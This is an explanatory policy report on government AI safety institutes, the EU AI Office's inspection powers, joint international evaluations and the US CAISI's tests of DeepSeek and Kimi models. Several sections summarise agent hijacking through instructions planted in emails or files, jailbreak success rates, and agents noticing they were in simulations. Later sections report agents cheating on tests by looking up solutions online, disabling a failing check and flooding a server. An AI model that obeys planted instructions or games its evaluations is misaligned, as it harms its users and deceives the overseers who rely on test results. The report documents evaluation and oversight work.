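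| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government announcement, April 2024; opened that November | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | Research, and tests by agreement | Network member |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Ministry announcement, January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Up to ₹200 million at first | Research and standards; no regulatory role | Outside the network |
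| France: INESIA | Government announcement, January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Staff of its member bodies | Tests by agreement | Network member |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Ministerial announcement, November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | Tests by agreement | Network member |
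| European Union: AI Office | Commission decision, January 2024; powers from the AI Act | European Commission | More than 100 staff across all its tasks | Can demand documents and model access, order changes and impose fines | Network member; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Agreement among research bodies, February 2025 | Its member institutions | Staff of its members | Research; the internet regulator handles compulsory checks | Outside the network |

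Japan's 2025 AI law gave the government some influence over companies without making its institute a regulator. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies.

Germany is still choosing between these models. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute, and four cities are competing to host it. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the digital industry association Bitkom wants a research body that studies only the threats from frontier models, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, employment, healthcare and policing as well. Wählisch thinks the government also has to decide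 who must act when the institute finds a serious danger. Without a formal process for sending test results to an official with the power to respond, even excellent research by the institute could have no effect.

### The EU AI Office's power to demand access

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's Executive Order 14110. Companies developing such models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and assess and reduce the models' risks. The duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

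The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before that date, describes how an inspection works:

1. The Commission issues a decision that specifies the kind of access it wants, the technical conditions and a deadline. It can set a minimum speed for the connection, so that a company can't obstruct the tests by supplying a slow one.
2. The company provides the access. This may include the model's source code and weights, the computers that host it, and tools for inspecting or changing the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have.
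3. The Commission can order the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did.
4. Commission staff, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, evaluate the model.

In 2024, the UK AISI had to negotiate for access to helpful-only models and for unlogged tests. The European Commission can demand similar access if that access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

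The European Commission can also act on what it finds. Its powers, which it lists in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, include orders to reduce a risk and requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with worldwide sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

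In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the European market. It needs preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These powers fall well short of a licensing system, because a company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before each release. A company can also avoid the Office's powers altogether by not offering a model in the EU.

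The Commission plans to use these powers sparingly. In 2025 it began holding "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a company's risk assessments with the company, and it calls these "a first tool of choice". It reserves formal demands for cases where the dialogues fail. Even unused, the powers may affect the dialogues, because a company that refuses to explain its tests now knows that the Commission can run its own.

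Staffing is a more serious limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can get help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which has held its first meeting, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act*.

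Outside evaluators may be harder to find. When the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule guards against obvious conflicts of interest, but the private evaluators with the most experience with frontier models gained much of it by working for the developers.

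The EU has postponed several of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI in fields such as hiring. Lawfare points out that the proposal for this delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

### The network's founding

At a summit in South Korea on 21 May 2024, governments issued the Seoul Statement of Intent, agreeing to link their institutes. Germany and Italy signed it, but neither became a founding member of the network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in September that Kenya would be the final founding member. The others were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

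Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised members to choose urgent work that benefited from collaboration, such as agreeing on standards for companies' safety frameworks. In these documents, developers say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous.

The members met in San Francisco in November 2024 and chose a broader programme. According to NIST's fact sheet, its four priorities were safety research, best practice in testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. Members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. The United States became the first chair. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated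 content. South Korea committed $1.8 million a year for four years.

In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as "technical organisations". The network was a forum for specialists and gave its members no authority over companies or one another.

### Three joint exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise before the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on academic knowledge, abilities in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model makes up facts that are not in the text it is supposed to use. Small differences in method and in how the teams optimised the model affected the scores. Two institutes could therefore examine the same model and report different abilities, which matters for any plan to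 let one government rely on another's tests.

In early 2025 the network's members tested whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which Singapore led, on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A full set had 699 prompts, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The institutes translated these from English into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. A third model judged every answer, and then people who knew the language did too.

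Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though results in every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. This was true of Japanese and Mandarin Chinese as well as languages with far less training data. Both models did worst on jailbreaks and best on intellectual property. In several languages they gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions, so a test that checked only for a warning would have counted those answers as safe.

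Vij and colleagues stress that most results came from a single run and that few people checked the answers in each language. Translation also caused problems, because a Japanese prompt that still contains English names is a different test from one a Japanese speaker would write.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two groups of tests. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as making a false identity. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or send money to a stranger.

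The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In the language exercise, pass rates had reached about 99% in the best categories. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show exactly how much harder it is to make an agent safe. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by misusing its tools, so the low scores reflect incompetence as well as dangerous behaviour. In English, the agents failed in some way to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

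The exercise gave stronger evidence about automated grading. The two judge models disagreed with human annotators in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They classed one request for an agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts while they worked, so independent annotators might have disagreed more. The agents also sometimes detected that they were in a simulation, which the testers attributed largely to unrealistic tools.

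Britain led the cyber tests. British, Australian and EU teams ran two downloadable models on Cybench, the set of 40 challenges that the Americans had used in 2024, and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. They changed one setting at a time, and most changes had little effect on the score. One model reached its text limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly improved its results because it used the extra text on approaches that did not work.

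When the testers removed an agent's tool for running Python programs, the agent often ran them through the command line instead. Ten attempts at each task gave little more certainty than five, so stopping at five could save a small institute a good deal of money. But both models were weak by later standards. A stronger agent might make better use of a larger allowance, so these findings need rechecking with each new generation of models.

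### The new name and the American role

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name left out "safety", which the British and American institutes had also dropped from their names earlier that year. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as the network's coordinator.

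By then the Trump administration had cancelled plans for the American institute's staff to attend the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the United States had not taken part in the agent exercise. Its part in the language exercise is less clear. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts all ten members as participants in that round, which also included cyber tests, but Vij and colleagues do not list the United States among the bodies that ran the language tests. These facts alone do not establish that the United States had withdrawn or that the network existed in name only.

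The United States remained in the network, and its institute, by then called CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting. In February 2026 NIST said that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" as the network's discussions went on, and that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. The United States influenced even the exercise it missed, because the cyber teams used CAISI's version of Cybench.

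In 2026, after its San Diego meeting, the network published its members' points of agreement and a list of open questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members met again in Seoul in July, alongside a major machine learning conference, and completed their first joint guide. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists guidance on agents as a priority for the next round.

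The network's *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It builds on a NIST draft and lists the United States as a member of the network. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before choosing a test, check that the test is not too easy for current models, and compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample of answers. Giving every model the same prompt makes the scores comparable, but one model may do badly only because the prompt does not suit it. To find out the most a model can do, the guide recommends adjusting the prompt and recording each change.

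The guide's advice is useful, but it leaves out the most difficult work: red-teaming, testing agents, studying how much a model helps people, and testing how a model tends to behave. It also excludes the interpretation of results, one of the subjects on which members wanted a common approach in 2024. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

The network's members therefore still discuss methods but, as far as the public record shows, no longer test models together. American policy doesn't fully explain the change, because nine members ran the agent exercise without the United States. The members' decision to concentrate on measurement is at least as likely a reason.

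### What institutes should share

Canada's institute has argued within the network for as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and methods, so that other institutes can repeat the test and judge whether two results are comparable. The institute would still withhold test questions on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, along with details of successful jailbreaks, because publishing them could help criminals and spoil the tests.

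The exception covers a lot, since Canada would often withhold the tests that governments worry about most. An institute in a smaller country could read a full description of a weapons test and still be unable to run it.

Adan and colleagues think control matters more than disclosure. They examined what each member did in the three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools to analyse the results. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the agent exercise. There is no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring system, which was especially unreliable in Kiswahili.

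They want every participant to have direct access to the models, lead part of the work and be free to publish. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models and could not, or preferred other tasks. Canada's position also makes the division hard to explain by national wealth alone. Either way, an institute that has never run an evaluation itself will find it difficult to check one that another country sends it.

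Members' legal powers can also make it harder to share findings. A company may be less willing to show UK AISI a model if the findings could reach the AI Office, which can impose fines. The AI Office must protect the business secrets it obtains in enforcement proceedings, and its outside experts must promise confidentiality. So although the AI Office has the strongest right of any member to see a model, it may be less free than the others to discuss it.

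In September 2026 more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister for compulsory testing before release, common standards and incident reporting. They also proposed exploring a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) supports the testing but doubts the case for a central body. It argues that too few institutions can examine a frontier model independently, and that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for evidence. It proposes building that ability in many places first and connecting them through common standards, like the separate organisations that run the internet.

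### Comparisons of national capacity

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) made the broadest comparison of the year, using public information up to the end of August to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators in six areas. Most countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, checking that companies comply, and accountability. On several indicators, including incident reporting and the ability to control how AI is deployed, at most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements.

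The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published the assessment. Zeng works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Ó hÉigeartaigh at the University of Cambridge, and several large Chinese technology companies contributed. The assessment leaves out military uses of AI, and its compilers warn against reading it as a ranking. Its main finding is still plausible, because a government can announce an institute quickly but needs years to train people who can test a frontier model.

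Prabhakar and colleagues compare seven countries and the EU, using only official policy as of August 2026. They ask whether a government's laws and guidance address serious risks, whether the responsible bodies have the means to implement them, whether the rules cover the whole life of an AI system, and what protection people affected by AI receive. They assess public benefit and innovation separately. Each score must be based on a particular provision so that readers can check it, and having more computers or a larger economy does not raise a country's score.

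In their account, the EU has binding duties, but their effect depends on enough staff and finished technical standards. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law and relies on executive policy, voluntary standards, existing agencies and the states. Singapore mostly uses guidance for industry. The method reveals when a government lacks the means to enforce a statute, even a famous one, but it measures what governments have written down and doesn't estimate how well they enforce their rules.

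The testing roles that Adan and colleagues recorded are a useful check on comparisons between institutes. Canada has an institute, a five-year budget and a published position on transparency, which would all count in its favour in such a comparison, but it has no documented model runs in the joint exercises. Its staff may run tests of their own that they do not publish.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

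None of the network's arrangements includes China, whose best models are only months behind the leading American ones. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) appeared shortly before the two governments moved toward cooperation. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

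Such a channel has a different purpose from joint testing. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a foreign network, for example, its home government could explain what had happened before the other side treated it as a deliberate attack. Neither government would have to show the other a model or reveal how it tests one, which makes the arrangement easier for rivals to accept. But a government can warn another only if it hears about the incident in time, and incident reporting was among the weakest areas that Qiao and colleagues found.

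## From safety institute to standards centre in the United States, January 2025 to March 2026

The American institute hosted the international network's first meeting two months before Donald Trump returned to the White House. On his first day, 20 January 2025, he revoked Executive Order 14110, which the institute had used to justify its existence. By June the institute had a new name and new duties concerning China. It still tested models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and still needed companies' consent to do so.

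### What the revocation ended and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which listed it as item (ggg) among many cancelled directives, according to Counsel Stack. This removed the instruction behind the companies' reports on training runs, red-team results and computing clusters. It also ended the White House AI Council and any deadlines that agencies had not yet met.

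Finished work mostly survived the revocation. NIST had issued its generative AI profile and its guidance on secure software under its own name, and companies could go on using both. Almost a year after the revocation, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) still cited both, along with the second draft of NIST's misuse guidance. The framework for screening DNA orders still applied to federally funded research in August 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the Trump administration's AI policy.

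Trump also left two of Biden's later directives in place for a time. An order on AI infrastructure, which Biden signed six days before leaving office, lasted until July 2025. The October 2024 memorandum, which put the institute in charge of unclassified testing, lasted until 2026, so the institute kept that assignment for more than a year after Trump revoked the order that had called for the memorandum.

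### Executive Order 14179 and the months of uncertainty

On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". The order, published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the White House advisers on science, on national security, and on AI and cryptocurrency 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might obstruct the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two 2024 memoranda on the government's own AI.

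Trump's order gave no instructions on testing models and did not mention the institute. The review was to begin immediately but had no deadline, so the staff did not know when they would learn whether their work counted as an obstacle. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025, the same month the administration kept the institute's staff away from the Paris summit.

### The new mandate

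On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's duties, and the table compares them with the institute's work under Biden.

| Subject | Under Biden | In Lutnick's mandate |
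|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Government's main contact for voluntary testing | Kept |
| Voluntary agreements | Signed with OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept, and open to outside evaluators as well as developers |
| Unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks | Led by the institute | Kept, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| Joint work with security agencies | TRAINS Taskforce | Coordination kept; the taskforce not named |
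| Guidelines and voluntary standards | Safety and misuse | Kept, with the emphasis on security |
| Models acting autonomously | A required subject of testing | Not mentioned |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | Tested where appropriate | Dropped |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Part of the original plan | Dropped |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Added: their abilities, spread, hidden "backdoors" and use for foreign influence |
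| International work | Shared methods with other institutes | Changed: resist "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards |

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", an odd charge against an institute that had never been able to regulate anybody. The phrase "demonstrable risks" mattered more in practice. It favoured work on risks that a tester can demonstrate, such as a model writing working attack code, over work on risks that are much harder to demonstrate in advance, such as the possibility that a future model might deceive its supervisors.

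Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Most of the testing duties carried over almost unchanged, which supports MacKenzie. Lutnick's changes support Carvao, because everything he added concerned foreign rivals and most of what he dropped concerned harm to ordinary people.

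### The AI Action Plan's evaluation tasks

The White House published the action plan on 23 July 2025. Most of its 103 recommendations were about matters other than testing, such as power supplies, data centres and exports. As a plan, it could not fund agencies or require a developer to hand over a model.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, was more ambitious on evaluation than the rhetoric about red tape might suggest. In it, the administration accepted that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given answer, and regarded this as a problem for military use. It wanted research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on keeping AI systems under control, and on resistance to attack. It also suggested that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

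According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing that January, CAISI's national security role under the plan was to lead evaluations of frontier models for new kinds of security flaw and for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. This was wider than the list Lutnick had given the month before the plan, which named neither nuclear weapons nor explosives.

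| Task | Agencies | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and publish results "as appropriate" | CAISI | Reports on DeepSeek in September 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking that December |
| Evaluate frontier models for weapons and security risks | CAISI, with security agencies | Work with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, with few public results |
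| Help agencies evaluate the AI they use | NIST and CAISI | In early 2026, a paper on the statistics of evaluation and an agreement to support testing in federal procurement |
| Remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | NIST still cited the framework under its original number in January 2026 |
| Bring outside experts together on measurement | Commerce, through the NIST AI Consortium | Consortium still operating |
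| Build realistic testbeds | Energy Department and National Science Foundation | Foundation had funded several by August 2026 |
| Write security standards for sensitive data centres | NIST, CAISI, defence and intelligence agencies | NIST had issued a first draft by August 2026 |

Two of CAISI's other tasks are less well documented. It was to convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare methods, and to help organise a "hackathon" in which academics would attack AI systems. In January 2026, the House Science Committee listed follow-up work on several of the plan's other recommendations, but none on these two. This is weak evidence that the work was not done, since meetings could have taken place without the committee's knowledge.

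Across the whole plan, the Wilson Center found that by 27 August 2026 agencies had completed a public output for seven recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work continued on nine, and the Center could not verify the other 33 from public information. It counted model evaluation among the more successful parts because CAISI had published several reports, but it found no evidence of how other agencies used the reports when buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

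Trump signed three executive orders on the day he released the plan. One, on "woke AI", required agencies to buy only language models that met principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A developer could help to show compliance by disclosing information such as its own evaluations of the model. The order gave companies a commercial reason to test for bias, although it applied only to government purchases.

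### The December 2025 order on state laws

Several states had meanwhile begun to write their own AI rules. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order set up a process for identifying state laws that the administration might challenge and tied the review to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge such laws in court.

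None of this created a federal testing standard to replace the state rules, and NIST's guidance remained voluntary. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state laws. If the courts struck down a state's rules before Congress acted, developers in that state could have fewer obligations than before.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's first large publication under its new name was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without asking the company. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, dated 30 September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Of the four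 American models, only gpt-oss has downloadable weights.

The testers used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies. The main findings were:

- **Ability:** The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks it solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks.
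- **Hijacking:** Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their data. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
- **Jailbreaks:** With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
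- **Political content:** DeepSeek models repeated four times as many false or misleading Communist Party narratives.

The American model in the cost comparison was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). If GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than V3.1, V3.1 cost about 54% more than GPT-5-mini (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). The comparison measures the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so a model with a lower price per word can still cost more overall if it needs more words. But it involves one small American model chosen from four, and a company running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines would face different costs.

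The hijacking figure is a ratio, so the danger depends on the underlying rates. A twelvefold rise from 1% to 12% would worry a company less than one from 8% to 96%. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because NIST gave both rates, and the 86-percentage-point difference is too large to be noise.

### Kimi K2 Thinking

A second report, in December, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 6 November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* described it as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models. The report also gives scores for the earlier models, so it is more complete than the DeepSeek announcement. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

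| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench: attack software through known flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench: capture-the-flag challenges | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repair real software faults | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA: difficult science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
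| SMT 2025: competition mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

"Behind the American leaders" fits the cyber and software results, but not the mathematics or science results. Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test and beat Opus 4 on the science questions. The gap in software engineering also looks smaller here than in the September announcement. Opus 4 solved 22% more tasks than V3.1, a difference of 12 percentage points. On Cybench, GPT-5 was far ahead of every other model, but Opus 4 led V3.1 by only seven points.

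CAISI also measured how often Kimi agreed with Communist Party talking points. The rate was about 26% when testers asked in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these percentages are not comparable with those in the earlier report.

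People were not using Kimi much. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the main model-sharing site as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

### The security of AI agents

An AI agent that handles email has to read messages from strangers. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a message, file or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the outside data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

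NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments that the institute published on 17 January 2025, three days before the revocation. NIST has since relabelled them as CAISI's work. The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, to test an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each trial, the agent was given an ordinary task, such as dealing with email, and came across planted instructions to do something harmful. The testers added more serious attacks to AgentDojo, including one that made the agent download and run an unknown program.

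The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes then designed new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the tasks and testing them on others. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated workplaces they had not been designed for.

Repeated attempts also helped the attackers, raising the average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The actual rate was lower because some attacks kept failing while others worked readily, so CAISI advised testers to report results for each harmful task. Separate results also help because an agent that sends a harmless email to a stranger is a much smaller problem than one that deletes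 the user's files and demands a ransom.

About a year later CAISI helped analyse a public contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. They hijacked every model at least once. Some models were much harder to hijack than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that beat a well-defended model often worked on weaker models too, but the reverse was rare.

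The September comparison is good evidence that DeepSeek's models were easier targets than the American ones, but it does little to show that the American models were safe. Their 8% jailbreak rate came from a common technique, and a low score can rise sharply when skilled people attack a particular model, as Sonnet's did from 11% to 81%.

CAISI also investigated cheating by agents in its own tests. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how software searched the records of past evaluations and people checked what it found. On Cybench, GPT-5 and OpenAI's older o3 looked up published solutions on the internet. On a coding test, OpenAI's o4-mini disabled a failing check instead of repairing the fault. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a specific flaw, but it flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding.

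Agents succeeded by cheating in about 0.3% of attempts on both Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified, and in 4.8% on CVE-Bench. CAISI treats these as minimum figures because its software may have missed cases. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* adds that failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing the loopholes, stating the rules in the prompt and reading the transcripts.

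CAISI turned to standards for agents in January 2026, when it asked companies and researchers how they secured their systems. Its notice covered hijacking, deliberately planted backdoors, and models that "pursue misaligned objectives" even though nobody has tampered with them. Lutnick's mandate had left out a similar concern about autonomous models, which CAISI now raised as a security question. CAISI did not need an executive order to issue the notice because it relied on NIST's statutory powers, which refer to the safety of AI systems.

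NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published on 17 February, set out a wider programme for CAISI. It would support industry-led standards, help maintain open-source protocols through which agents communicate, and study agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank, for example, needs to know whose agent is requesting money and what the owner has allowed. By March 2026 the initiative consisted mainly of consultations, with meetings on particular industries due to start in April.

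### Science or trade policy

Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation by claiming that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation covered three models from one Chinese company, so it could not support such broad claims about foreign AI. Politicians used the report immediately. Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, who hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices.

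In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford, who develops AI models without the usual safeguards, pointed out that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware. Data sent to DeepSeek's own app goes to China, but someone who downloads the weights can run them without sending data to anyone. He also objected that CAISI had used private benchmarks, had not looked for American bias in American models, and had left out other open models such as Meta's Llama. In his view, DeepSeek's weak safeguards reflected a small safety budget and had little to do with China.

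Part of this is correct. Poor resistance to jailbreaks is a defect, not evidence of espionage, and American models had shown the same defect in the government tests of 2024. But a model can be hijacked wherever it runs. If a company installs DeepSeek on its own servers and lets it read email, an attacker with no connection to China may still steal the company's passwords.

The complaint about open models is only half right, because the comparison included gpt-oss. Its results complicate the official message more than Hartford allowed. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on software repair, science and mathematics, but lost to it on both cyber tests. In 2025, the claim that "American AI dominates" was true of the best closed models, but much less so of models that anyone could download.

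Private benchmarks are harder to judge. Outsiders can't check them, but they keep test questions out of a model's training data. CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro offers a partial check for bias against Chinese models. NIST reported that V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on PortBench, a private software test. The gap was slightly larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 73% and 41%. If CAISI had built PortBench to make Chinese models look bad, the gap should have been smaller for the American model.

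There are other reasons to trust the measurements. The cheating CAISI exposed came mostly from American models, and some of it had raised their scores on the benchmarks used to compare them with DeepSeek. It was too rare to explain GPT-5's lead of more than 30 points on Cybench, but an agency interested only in propaganda had no reason to disclose the cheating. In 2026 CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably harder to hijack than other open models. NIST found that publicly available attacks never succeeded against the model. CAISI assessed the cyber abilities of a later Kimi model jointly with the British institute, which does not answer to Lutnick.

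Trade policy shows most clearly in the choice of subjects. The action plan directed CAISI to publish its findings on Chinese models but not those on American ones. For this period, NIST's list of the centre's output contains no successor to the detailed 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A reader could therefore learn a good deal about DeepSeek's weaknesses but very little about what CAISI had found in unreleased American models. Even if the individual scores are accurate, together they give a lopsided view of the risks.

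### Money, staff and attempts at a statute

In his announcement, Lutnick gave CAISI at least as much work as its predecessor but did not mention a budget or staff numbers. Congress had given the earlier institute $10 million to start with in 2024. The action plan recommended recruiting leading AI researchers into CAISI and other agencies, which would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

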